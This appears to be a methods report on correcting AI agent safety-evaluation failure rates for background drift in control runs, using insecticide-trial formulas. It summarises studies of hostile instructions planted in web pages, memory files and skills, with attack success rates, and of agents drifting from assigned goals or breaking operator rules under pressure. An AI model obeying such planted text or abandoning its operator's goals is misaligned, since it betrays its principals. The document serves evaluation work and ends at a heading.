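# Correcting AI Agent Safety Failure Rates for Drift in Untreated Control Runs

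## Why untreated runs of an agent also fail

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes some text, the program reads that text as an action (open a file, send an email, buy a stock), and the program adds the result to the text the model reads next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, describes one round of the loop as a chain: state, output, action, observation, new state. A long-running agent repeats this loop dozens or thousands of times with little or no human supervision.

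A safety evaluation counts how often an agent does something it should not. For example, a coding agent might break a privacy rule its operator set, or an agent managing a portfolio might buy stocks its instructions told it to avoid. Usually the evaluator is testing a particular danger, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, a stream of emails urging the agent to change course, or a false entry in its memory. The treatment is the factor whose effect the evaluator is testing. A treated run includes the treatment, while a control run uses the same task, agent, environment, budget and scoring without it.

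Suppose 40 of 100 treated runs fail, and 15 of 100 control runs also fail. The treated rate, *p*, is 40%, and the background rate, *c*, is 15%. An evaluator who reports that the hostile text makes the agent fail 40% of the time overstates its effect, because some of those 40 runs would have failed without it. Entomologists had the same problem when they tested insecticides, since some insects die without any poison, and they devised formulas to correct for it.

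In this report, background drift means any departure from the intended behaviour in the control runs, where the agent receives no treatment. The departure can develop gradually or happen on the agent's first action.

### Where the drift comes from

The most obvious reason untreated runs fail is chance. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, then software called the decoder picks one, normally by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens, the most probable one has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

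An unlikely token can change an agent's action, whereas in a chatbot it often changes only the wording slightly. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that either looks up an order or escalates the case to a human, two commands that differ by a few tokens. Runs that choose different commands then receive different results and have different histories, and nothing makes them converge again. A web page or database may also change between runs.

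On most servers, control runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round when they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the effect to server traffic. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

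The lab then rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. On a separate test job, the faster of the lab's two versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but an evaluator who rents a model through a company's interface usually can't choose whether to use them.

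Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of one small reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between combinations, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. The same model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve BF16 combinations. Yuan and colleagues partly attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads finish, but Thinking Machines Lab says this order plays no part in ordinary text generation. The dispute hardly matters to an evaluator, since two runs with the same settings can diverge on either account.

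*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard set of 500 real software bugs to fix. Every task was run ten times under each of twelve setups. A setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used, and temperature 0 did not reliably reduce the variation. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but at token 94 one chose to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and fixed the bug.

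An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to turn off sampling and get cleaner controls may also change the background failure rate. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same software. The unsolved tasks are failures to fix bugs, not safety failures, but there is no obvious reason why temperature wouldn't affect safety failures too.

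Randomness determines which of many possible paths a run takes, but does not by itself make an agent misbehave. The background rate is the share of those paths that end badly. The remaining source of drift is the agent's own output, which accumulates in its context (the text it reads before each step) and influences what it does next. This makes the paths worse as they get longer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this with a deliberately simple task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, yet accuracy per turn fell as it went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the history with invented past answers and controlled what share of them were wrong. Even when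 every past answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

Larger models were no less likely to make new mistakes because of earlier ones, but models that reason at length before they answer ("thinking" models) did not have this problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites both findings as the current state of knowledge. Self-reinforcing drift is therefore possible but not inevitable, and an evaluator of a current reasoning model should check for it rather than assume it.

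### Drift without an attack

The fullest early test of drift in a safety-relevant setting is Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio under a stated goal, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies held. A competing goal, profit, called for different stocks, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The researchers compared a plain baseline with three other conditions:

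- In the pressure condition, news stories and emails from stakeholders argued for the competing goal over 30 steps.
- In the goal-switching condition, nobody argued for anything. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, and then to go back to cutting emissions.
- The last condition combined the two.

The researchers scored each run on the share of the budget that went into the right stocks. If the baseline run put 80% into those stocks and the matching test run put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

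Pressure made the models drift. With profit as the official goal and an ordinary prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models, and a more emphatic prompt cut them substantially. But the goal-switching condition is the relevant one for the background rate, because models drifted there without any pressure, and drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, and across 240 runs it never put less of its budget into the right stocks than its baseline did. An evaluator measuring how hostile emails affect an agent during such a switch would use a switch without emails as the control run, and GPT-4o mini often fails that control run.

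Arike and colleagues also investigated what caused the drift. Most of it went away when they replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own turns with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense turns. This fits the idea that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

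Whenever a test run did better than its baseline, the researchers recorded a zero instead of a negative number before averaging the scores. Chance differences between the two runs can therefore raise the average but never lower it, so a small positive score may not reflect any drift.

Those models are now old, and newer ones drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models and variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same simulation. They showed essentially no drift under 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. If neither treated nor control runs fail, the failure rate needs no correction.

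When newer models took over runs in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, and most varied a great deal from one run to the next. Some thinking models identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it properly, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the running-total result. Runs of the same model also differed notably when the goal switched. Not all of this variance comes from the agent. Each experiment used only ten seeds, and each seed also determined which stocks were on offer and which pressure messages the agent saw.

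How often coding agents break rules without pressure can vary widely by model. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) compared rule-breaking with and without pressure in three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its rules without pressure, while the other models sometimes did. In the sharpest contrast, GPT-5 mini went from no violations without pressure to nearly constant violations with it. An evaluator can attribute that jump to the pressure with little correction, but a correction is needed when the agent already misbehaves without pressure.

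### When the score hides the drift

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's actions can change a great deal between runs while its score stays the same. The study used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and places medical orders. Two small models ran each task five times at each of two temperatures, with identical inputs, for a total of 1,000 runs.

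Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 was the most erratic combination. It placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the 50 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and on 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. In one task it filed the same blood pressure reading in three different ways, once with the systolic figure under the code for diastolic pressure. Runs in this group always diverged on the agent's first turn rather than gradually.

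On 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed all five runs, but in a different way each time. The benchmark gave all of these runs the same failing score. The study found no tasks on which the agent passed every run while changing what it ordered.

The background rate depends on what the evaluator counts. By the benchmark's verdict, that Llama setup failed 82% of its untreated runs, which leaves a treatment very little room to show an effect. If the evaluator counts changed orders instead, two runs of the same task disagreed 78% of the time on average, a measure closely related to what later sections call the stochastic floor. Neither number should be generalized to other setups, because both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such divergence exists, not that it is this common elsewhere.

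*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, once agents have drifted, and a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. These figures also should not be applied to other settings, because they come from a simulation of 847 workflows with synthetic labels, not from deployed agents. The paper describes its results as simulated and projected, but it also mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for field data. It compares workflows that scored badly on a stability index with workflows that scored well, rather than treated runs with controls. For these reasons, the 42% should not be used as a background rate in a correction.

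The evaluator's result of 40 failures in 100 treated runs and 15 in 100 control runs is therefore not unusual. Reading the transcripts is of limited help. A transcript may show the agent obeying the hostile text, but it cannot show what the agent would have done in the same run without that text, and small early differences can change the course of a run. The evaluator does have the two failure rates, and needs to estimate from them how much of the treated rate is due to the treatment.

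## Choosing and running the untreated controls

The background rate depends on what the evaluator leaves out of the control runs. Suppose the treatment is an email telling a coding agent to upload a customer file. Deleting the email from the control runs removes the hostile instruction, but it also removes an interruption and shortens the agent's context. If the treated runs fail more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

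### What "untreated" means

The simplest control run has nothing inserted. It rules out the explanation that the agent would have failed anyway, and it shows how many extra failures such emails will cause. It can't show whether the instruction caused those failures or whether any long email would have caused them too. Length is a plausible cause, because in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the task went on even when every past answer was correct.

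To rule out length as the cause of a difference, the evaluator can run a control with inert filler of the same length in the same place. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study persona drift, a model's loss of its trained assistant manner during long coding sessions. Persona drift is not a safety failure, but the same design can be used for safety failures. The researchers copied the context of a recorded 9,643-step session at twelve points and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They then discarded the copy, so no question could influence a later answer. The control context held meaningless Latin-style text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap was the filler score minus the real-session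 score. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of 23 models.

The size of the measured effect depended heavily on the choice of control. Claude Sonnet 5's answers after real coding sessions scored 0.200 points lower than its answers after meaningless filler text, and 0.684 points lower than its answers with no history. An evaluator who used only the no-history control would have attributed the whole 0.684-point drop to the coding sessions, although filler alone produced most of it.

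Filler can also improve behaviour. Ding and colleagues found that a short corrective exchange reminding the model it was an AI assistant raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Filler alone therefore produced between a quarter and a half of the apparent benefit. In a safety evaluation, an irrelevant message might also pull a drifting agent back to its task, and the filler controls would then fail less often than controls with nothing inserted.

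An ordinary email of the same length and layout, but without the instruction, is a better substitute for the hostile email than Latin filler. It also rules out the explanation that any readable email would have distracted the agent. Ding and colleagues similarly replaced the real session with a shuffled one or one from an unrelated project. The scores hardly moved, so the drift came from coding-session text in general, not from that session's history.

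A model's response to a text can depend on the text's apparent source as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the label raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. To test whether an agent obeys an instruction because of its apparent source, an evaluator should therefore keep the text the same and change the source.

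A treatment that starts partway through a recorded run needs a different control, which is to restart the agent from the same step with nothing changed. Suppose an evaluator takes a recording that ended safely, inserts a false memory at step 12 and restarts the agent from there 100 times, and 30 of the restarts fail. Some of those 30 might have failed without the memory, because the evaluator picked a recording that happened to end safely. If 12 of 100 unchanged restarts from step 12 fail, the net difference is 18 percentage points.

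Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls this the null intervention. The software keeps the recorded actions for every step before the chosen one, has the same model decide the chosen step again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this gives a distribution of outcomes from one state, which removes both the effect of chance in the original recording and any effect of restarting.

Redrawing a decision also gives the agent a fresh chance at every later one. If the decision that matters comes at step 20, redrawing an irrelevant one at step 5 will still change how often the run fails. Shah therefore identifies the step that committed the agent to failure as the latest one where a redraw changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. This method found the right step in a three-step artificial model with a known answer, but Shah did not validate it on real agents.

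Missing controls can leave a result almost impossible to interpret. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, put 25 agents in a simulated desert with little water and let them rewrite their own moral rules. A few agents with ruthless characters added rules that protected others. Scarcity might explain this, but so might the model's training to be helpful. The prompt might also be responsible, since it showed each agent its original and current self-descriptions together, which hints that a change is expected. The researchers list the controls that would help to separate these explanations:

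- agents with no assigned character, to show what the model does by default
- a world with plenty of water, or with nothing to do, to separate scarcity from the passage of time
- a prompt that leaves out the original self-description, to remove the hint
- repeats with new random seeds, to measure chance variation

Ng and colleagues had run none of these controls when they published. Their condition named "control" was a low dose of the treatment, since agents in it still lost water every turn. With the first random seed, only 3 of the 25 survived.

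### What has to match

The best worked example of matched controls is in *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist between tasks. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, stores memory and calls tools. Each of the 328 cases plants an attacker's text in something the harness stores, such as a memory file or a reusable skill, and later gives the agent a harmless task during which the text may take effect. The researchers ran each case in five versions, or arms, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness.

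| Arm | What the researchers changed | Successful attacks (of 279) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | Nothing | 72 |
| Clean source | Put harmless text in place of the attacker's | 1 |
| No persistence | Blocked or deleted the stored text before the next stage | 7 |
| Cleanup | Deleted the stored text just before the final task | 5 |
| No trigger | Put an unrelated task in place of the final task | 0 |

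The clean-source arm is closer than the no-trigger arm to a control run as defined here, since it keeps the task and removes only the attacker's text. Its rate is 1 in 279, or 0.4%. The zero in the no-trigger arm is a less suitable background rate because that arm changes the task, and an agent asked to do something unrelated may never get the opportunity to commit the violation. The 7 and 5 are not background rates, because the agent still encountered the attacker's text in those arms. They measure how much the attack depends on that text persisting until the final task.

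Zhang and colleagues attribute the single clean-source success to a local marker of a violation, not to the spread of the attacker's text. That success still belongs in the background rate, which includes false alarms as well as real failures. The same scoring rule applied to the attack runs and could have produced the same false alarm there.

On the full benchmark, 81 of 328 attacks (24.7%) succeeded against the same model and harness. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing this rate with the controls in place of the 72 of 279 (25.8%). The 279 are the cases with a valid result in all five arms, so each arm's rate describes the same cases. The other 49 lack a complete set of controls and may be easier or harder to attack. The two success rates are close here, but they may not be in another study.

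Apart from the named change, the arms shared the same harness version, permissions, time limits, starting files, order of stages and threshold for a violation. The harness can affect results as much as the model does. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 16.9% of the time in Claude Code and 4.0% in Codex CLI. Control runs in one harness are therefore a poor baseline for treated runs in another, even with the same model.

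**Version and date.** A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, and server load can affect the output. An evaluator who finishes all the treated runs in March and starts the controls in April can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the treatment. Mixing treated and control runs in random order, and recording the model version and time of each, addresses this and takes little extra work. Controls from an earlier experiment lack this protection because they weren't mixed with the treated runs.

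**Budget and horizon.** Both arms need the same limits on steps, tokens and time, and the evaluator should score them at the same step. Ding and colleagues looked for the start of persona drift in four Claude models, using 25 answers per arm at each of eight points:

- Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 points at the first step.
- Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5.
- Sonnet 4.6 was at 0.04 at step 5 and 0.68 by step 25.
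- Opus 4.1 showed no onset in 1,500 steps.

A ten-step control run would have caught the drift in the first two models but missed it in Sonnet 4.6. The evaluator also can't infer when drift begins from a related model. Newer models differ just as much. In a September 2026 extension, the average gap was 1.20 points for Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Results from small samples can also be misleading. In an earlier pilot with five answers per arm, Haiku 4.5's gap on the first step was 0.60, but with 25 answers it was 0.24 and indistinguishable from zero.

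**Scoring.** The same scorer should grade both arms without knowing which is which. When Ding and colleagues had five judge models grade their larger set of sessions, the average gap ranged from +0.166 with one judge to −0.116 with another. If one judge had graded the real sessions and another the filler, the difference between judges could have been larger than the drift. They also asked 22 of the models factual questions that drift should not affect, such as the capital of France, and the gap was exactly zero for 21 of them. The exception was DeepSeek V3, where empty responses had left one of the five filler answers unscored. I expect few safety evaluators include questions like these, though they take almost no effort to add.

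Some runs crash or time out, and counting them as safe lowers the failure rate of whichever arm crashes more. Zhang and colleagues excluded such runs from both the failures and the total, and repeated a run only when a technical fault had spoiled it. They separately counted runs that had no technical fault but in which the model didn't complete the required work. The evaluator should still compare the share of excluded runs in each arm, because if a hostile text makes an agent crash, excluding the run hides that effect.

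### Starting both runs from one state

If the treatment is present from the start, each run can begin in a fresh copy of the environment. A treatment introduced at step 500 is harder to test, because two runs of the same task will usually have diverged by then. The evaluator therefore needs to split one run at that step into a treated and a control continuation.

When an agent's context gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this compression affects the agent's next actions. At 590 compressions in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps, the researchers let the agent continue from the same point for up to five actions, either with the new summary or with the recent history left intact. They ran three to five continuations of each kind per compression,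 4,640 in all.

The uncompressed continuations measure how many mistakes the agent makes without compression. Compared with these controls, compression added 0.108 blocked or failed actions per continuation at the first step, or about 11 per 100 continuations. The controls may still contain an earlier summary, so the 0.108 is the effect of one more compression, not the effect of compression versus none.

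An average like this can hide a very uneven effect. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that most compressions do mild harm and a few do severe harm. An evaluator should look at the net difference for each starting state as well as the mean, which requires several continuations per arm from each state.

Min and colleagues rebuilt each state by running the recorded commands again without the model. They checked that both arms had used the same commands, but not that the commands had led to the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce AI Research, point out that identical commands can lead to different states if anything in the environment is random. They found AppWorld consistent in small checks, so the 0.108 may well be sound, but nobody has verified the 590 states.

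Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested how severe this problem can be, using a fixed script in place of the model so that any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored five copies of it, and compared the copies with the live run as it continued. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points in both conditions, but they differed from the live run at 9 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher.

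The restored copies differed from the live run because the snapshot did not record how many random numbers the run had used. A program typically draws random numbers from a long fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The live run was already partway through the sequence at the time of the snapshot, but every restored copy started again from the beginning. As a result, all the copies had the same tool failures and the live run had different ones. Saving the position in the sequence and restoring it with the snapshot fixed the problem at all 24 points. Replaying the recorded commands from the beginning with the same seed also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

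The script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so every run ended with the same final score no matter how many calls failed. Only a comparison of the individual calls revealed the difference in failures.

If the treated and control runs both start from the same restored snapshot, they share the fault, so the difference between them can still be valid. Comparing a restored treated run with the original live run is riskier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such a mismatch changes the behaviour of an agent with a real model.

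They propose that researchers report how often an unedited restored run agrees with the live one, and they found no earlier study of this kind that had done so. How closely the runs must agree depends on the claim. An evaluator who compares single runs to conclude that a false memory caused a particular failure needs an exact replay. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator only needs restored runs to fail as often as live ones would, within a margin fixed in advance.

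A practical check, based on their test, takes four steps:

1. Save the files, databases, agent memory and position in every random sequence.
2. Continue the live run with a fixed script and record each call and result.
3. Restore the snapshot, run the same script, and compare every call.
4. Change something in a snapshot on purpose and confirm that the check notices.

The last step cannot detect anything the snapshot never contained, so the comparison with the live run is also necessary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check had this limitation, although it caught all 45 changes they made to saved fields. They also found that restoring AppWorld by copying its database files could have no effect and give no error message, because the program was still using a version held in memory.

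### Sharing random numbers

Once the starting states match, the evaluator can also give both runs in a pair the same random events. If a web search fails at step 30 of the treated run, it fails at step 30 of the control run too. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. It can make the estimate of the net difference more precise without changing its expected value.

To see by how much, let *T* be 1 if the treated run fails and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be the same for the control run. The variance of the difference within a pair is

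Var(*T* − *C*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + *c*(1 − *c*) − 2 Cov(*T*, *C*).

With the earlier rates of 40% and 15%, the first two terms add up to 0.3675. If the runs are unrelated, the covariance is zero and this sum is the variance. At best, every control run that fails is paired with a treated run that also fails. The covariance is then 0.15 − 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the variance falls to 0.1875. So in this example, pairing could roughly halve the number of runs needed for a given precision, though real gains will be smaller.

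A treated run and its paired control need to get the same random draws at the same points. If the treated agent makes one extra tool call, it uses up one extra random number, and every later draw shifts. Using a separate random sequence for each purpose, or tying each draw to the step number, reduces this problem. Each pair also needs its own seed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp used one fixed seed throughout, their 24 live runs contained only four distinct patterns of tool failures. An evaluator who counted those as 24 independent runs would be far too confident in the results.

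Sharing the model's own randomness is harder. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time reproduces its output exactly with a fixed seed. But the treated and control contexts differ as soon as the treatment appears, and from then on the same random number can produce different words, a problem Shah leaves unsolved.

An evaluator may be unable to repeat a hosted model's response exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Still, an evaluator who can't reproduce a call shouldn't assume that using the same seed gives the model the same random numbers in both arms. The evaluator can still use the same random numbers for the environment in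 both arms, and can account for the model's randomness by running each arm several times from each state. The number of runs depends on how wide an interval the evaluator will accept.

### Checklist of faults

Most of these faults leave traces that an evaluator can look for before calculating a corrected rate.

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The snapshot omits part of the state | Restored runs agree with one another but not with the live run |
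| Control runs share one seed by accident | Many runs have identical sequences of tool errors |
| One run leaves files or memories for the next | Failure rates depend on run order, or control runs contain traces of the treatment |
| The arms cover different cases | Totals differ, or some case numbers appear in only one arm |
| One arm breaks more often | The shares of crashes, timeouts and unfinished runs differ |
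| The treatment never reached the agent | Treated transcripts don't contain the inserted text |
| The control task offers no chance to fail | Control runs never reach the point where the violation could happen |
| The filler is not inert | Filler controls and controls with no insertion fail at different rates |
| The model or service changed | The control failure rate shifts from one date to another |
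| The scorer treats the arms differently | A gap appears on questions the treatment should not affect |
| The final score is too coarse | Actions differ between runs while every score agrees |

Data left over from one run can affect the next. During development of the desert simulation, database writes from one condition could overlap with the setup of the next. Ng and colleagues added a full reset between conditions before their second experiment, and they also recommend using separate databases or processes.

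## Computing the corrected rate with Abbott's and Schneider-Orelli's formulas

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks twice, once with a hostile text inserted and once without. The agent fails 67 of the treated runs and 35 of the control runs. Subtracting gives a net difference of 32 percentage points, which is a fair count of the extra failures but understates how potent the text is. About 35 of the treated runs would have failed anyway, so the text could make a visible difference in only about 65. It made 32 of those fail, so the corrected rate is 32/65, or 49%.

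No published agent evaluation appears to use this correction under its usual name. The closest studies, such as Min and colleagues' measurement of the harm from context compression, subtract the control result but don't divide. The division makes sense only for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Min and colleagues counted blocked or failed actions, and one continuation can contain several, so subtraction alone was right for their data.

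### Where the formulas come from

W. S. Abbott worked for the US Bureau of Entomology, where the job was to enforce a 1910 law on insecticides. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, gave a formula that removes the deaths an insecticide did not cause. The Journal of the American Mosquito Control Association reprinted the two-page paper in 1987, and entomologists still use the formula. It works with survivors:

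corrected rate = (control survivors − treated survivors) / control survivors

An agent run survives if it ends without a failure. The example has 65 surviving control runs and 33 surviving treated runs, so the corrected rate is (65 − 33)/65 = 49%. *Eco-Friendly Management of Acanthoscelides obtectus Through Individual and Combined Applications* (Sönmez, 2026) used this form of the formula for bean weevils, with the percentage of live insects in each group.

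Finney (1952) points out in *Probit Analysis*, a statistical handbook for this kind of test, that Tattersfield and Morris used the same correction a year before Abbott, and that it follows from a well-known rule for combining independent probabilities. Finney also applies it to tests of poisons on insect eggs, some of which are unfertilised and would never hatch, and to tests of fungicides on spores, some of which would not germinate anyway. The control batch may be untreated, or it may get the spray liquid without the poison, which is equivalent to using inert filler.

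In 1947 Schneider-Orelli, an entomologist who also wrote *Land- und forstwirtschaftliche Entomologie*, a history of farm and forest entomology in Zurich, published a version that works with deaths. In the notation for agents, where *p* is the treated rate and *c* the background rate, it is

corrected rate = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The example gives (0.67 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.32/0.65, which is again 49%. Belsky, Biddinger and Joshi (2021), in *Whole-Body Acute Contact Toxicity of Formulated Insecticide Mixtures to Blue Orchard Bees*, chose Schneider-Orelli's formula because they had recorded dead bees and Abbott's formula uses the number of live ones. This saved a conversion and a possible error but did not affect their results.

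### Why the two formulas agree

Suppose both arms start with *n* runs. Then *n*(1 − *c*) control runs and *n*(1 − *p*) treated runs survive. Putting these into Abbott's formula gives

[*n*(1 − *c*) − *n*(1 − *p*)] / [*n*(1 − *c*)] = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The *n* cancels, leaving Schneider-Orelli's formula. If the arms start with different numbers, the evaluator has to convert the counts into percentages before using Abbott's formula.

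This matters for agents because runs crash. Suppose ten of the 100 treated runs crash and the evaluator excludes them, leaving 90, of which 60 fail and 30 survive. All 100 control runs finish, and 65 survive. With raw counts, Abbott's formula gives (65 − 30)/65 = 54%. With percentages, a third of the treated runs survive, and the formula gives (65 − 33.3)/65 = 49%. The ten crashed runs have raised the first figure because it counts them as failures caused by the text. (Perhaps the text did cause the crashes, but then the evaluator should count them as failures openly, in both arms.)

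### When the population changes size

In a field trial, nobody controls how many insects each plot starts with, and the insects breed and move around during the test. Henderson and Tilton dealt with this in 1955 by adding a count before the treatment. Write Tb and Ta for the numbers in the treated plot before and after, and Cb and Ca for the same counts in the control plot. Their formula is

corrected rate = 1 − (Ta/Tb) × (Cb/Ca).

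*Management of Mango Hopper, Idioscopus clypealis, Using Chemical Insecticides and Neem Oil* describes a typical use. The researchers counted hoppers on each flower cluster just before spraying, and again one, three and seven days later.

Sun and Shepard's 1947 formula makes the same correction using percentages. It subtracts the control plot's percentage drop from the treated plot's, then divides by 100 minus the control plot's drop. *Nanocarrier-Loaded Imidaclothiz Promotes Plant Uptake and Decreases Pesticide Residue* uses a correction of this form for aphids on tobacco. The formula looks like Schneider-Orelli's with drops in place of death rates, but a drop is negative when the population grows. Since the drops are 1 − Ta/Tb and 1 − Ca/Cb, substituting them gives Henderson and Tilton's formula.

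A 2026 study of bacterial compounds that kill fall armyworm, *Insecticidal metabolites from Serratia marcescens associated with the fall armyworm (Spodoptera frugiperda)*, follows the usual practice of choosing Abbott's formula for laboratory tests and Henderson and Tilton's for field trials. No untreated larvae died in the laboratory, so the planned Abbott correction was not needed.

Most agent evaluations resemble the laboratory. The evaluator knows how many runs each arm started with, and a run can't reproduce, so Abbott's or Schneider-Orelli's formula is enough. The field formulas become useful when the evaluator counts things in the agent's environment that exist before the treatment and can increase during the run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent maintains a knowledge base and the evaluator counts its correct entries:

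| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (false memory inserted) | 150 | 90 | −40% |
| Control | 200 | 240 | +20% |

Abbott's formula on the final counts gives (240 − 90)/240 = 63%, which is too high because the treated knowledge base started smaller. Schneider-Orelli's formula has no sensible value for *c* because the control knowledge base grew. Henderson and Tilton's formula gives 1 − (90/150) × (200/240) = 50%, and Sun and Shepard's gives (40 + 20)/(100 + 20) = 50%. This means the treated knowledge base ended with half the correct entries it would have had if it had grown at the same rate as the control.

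### Deriving the correction

The formula for failure rates follows from a simple model of why treated runs fail. In this model, background drift would make some runs fail, the treatment would make some fail even without drift, and the two groups can overlap. The evaluator wants to know θ, the share of runs that the treatment would make fail without drift.

1. **Assume the treatment never rescues a run.** Every treated run that background drift would have ruined then still fails.
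2. **Assume the background is the same in both arms.** Drift then ruins a share *c* of the treated runs, as it does of the control runs, and a share 1 − *c* is left for the treatment to affect.
3. **Assume independent action.** Whether the treatment would ruin a run is unrelated to whether drift would. The treatment therefore ruins the same share, θ, of the remaining runs as it would of all runs, which adds θ(1 − *c*) to the failures.
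4. **Add the two shares.** The treated rate is *p* = *c* + θ(1 − *c*).
5. **Solve for θ.** Subtracting *c* and dividing by 1 − *c* gives θ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). This works as long as some control runs survive.

Finney gives the same equation for insects, "providing that the two types of mortality operate independently".

The no-rescue assumption is safer for insects than for agents, because no poison will make an unfertilised egg hatch, but a hostile email might interrupt an agent that was about to break a rule for some other reason. Even irrelevant messages can have this effect, as Ding and colleagues' filler exchanges did. If a treatment causes failures in some runs and prevents them in others, *p* reflects only the net effect, and the corrected rate understates the failures the treatment caused.

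The equal-background assumption depends on how well the control runs match the treated runs. If they are badly matched, *c* is the wrong number to subtract, and the error can't be detected from the formula.

Independent action lets the evaluator extend the result to runs that would have failed anyway. In the example, 65 runs would have been safe without the hostile text, and it made 32 of them fail. Under independent action, it would also have made about 49% of the other 35 fail, or 17 runs, even without drift. The evaluator can't identify those 17, because a run that fails for two reasons looks like any other failure. Adding them to the 32 gives a treatment-alone rate of 49 runs out of 100. If independent action is false, the estimate of 17 is wrong, but 32 out of 65 is still the failure rate among runs that would otherwise have been safe.

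The derivation applies to long-run rates, but the evaluator has only 100 runs per arm, so the 49% is an estimate and needs an interval around it.

### Which figure to report

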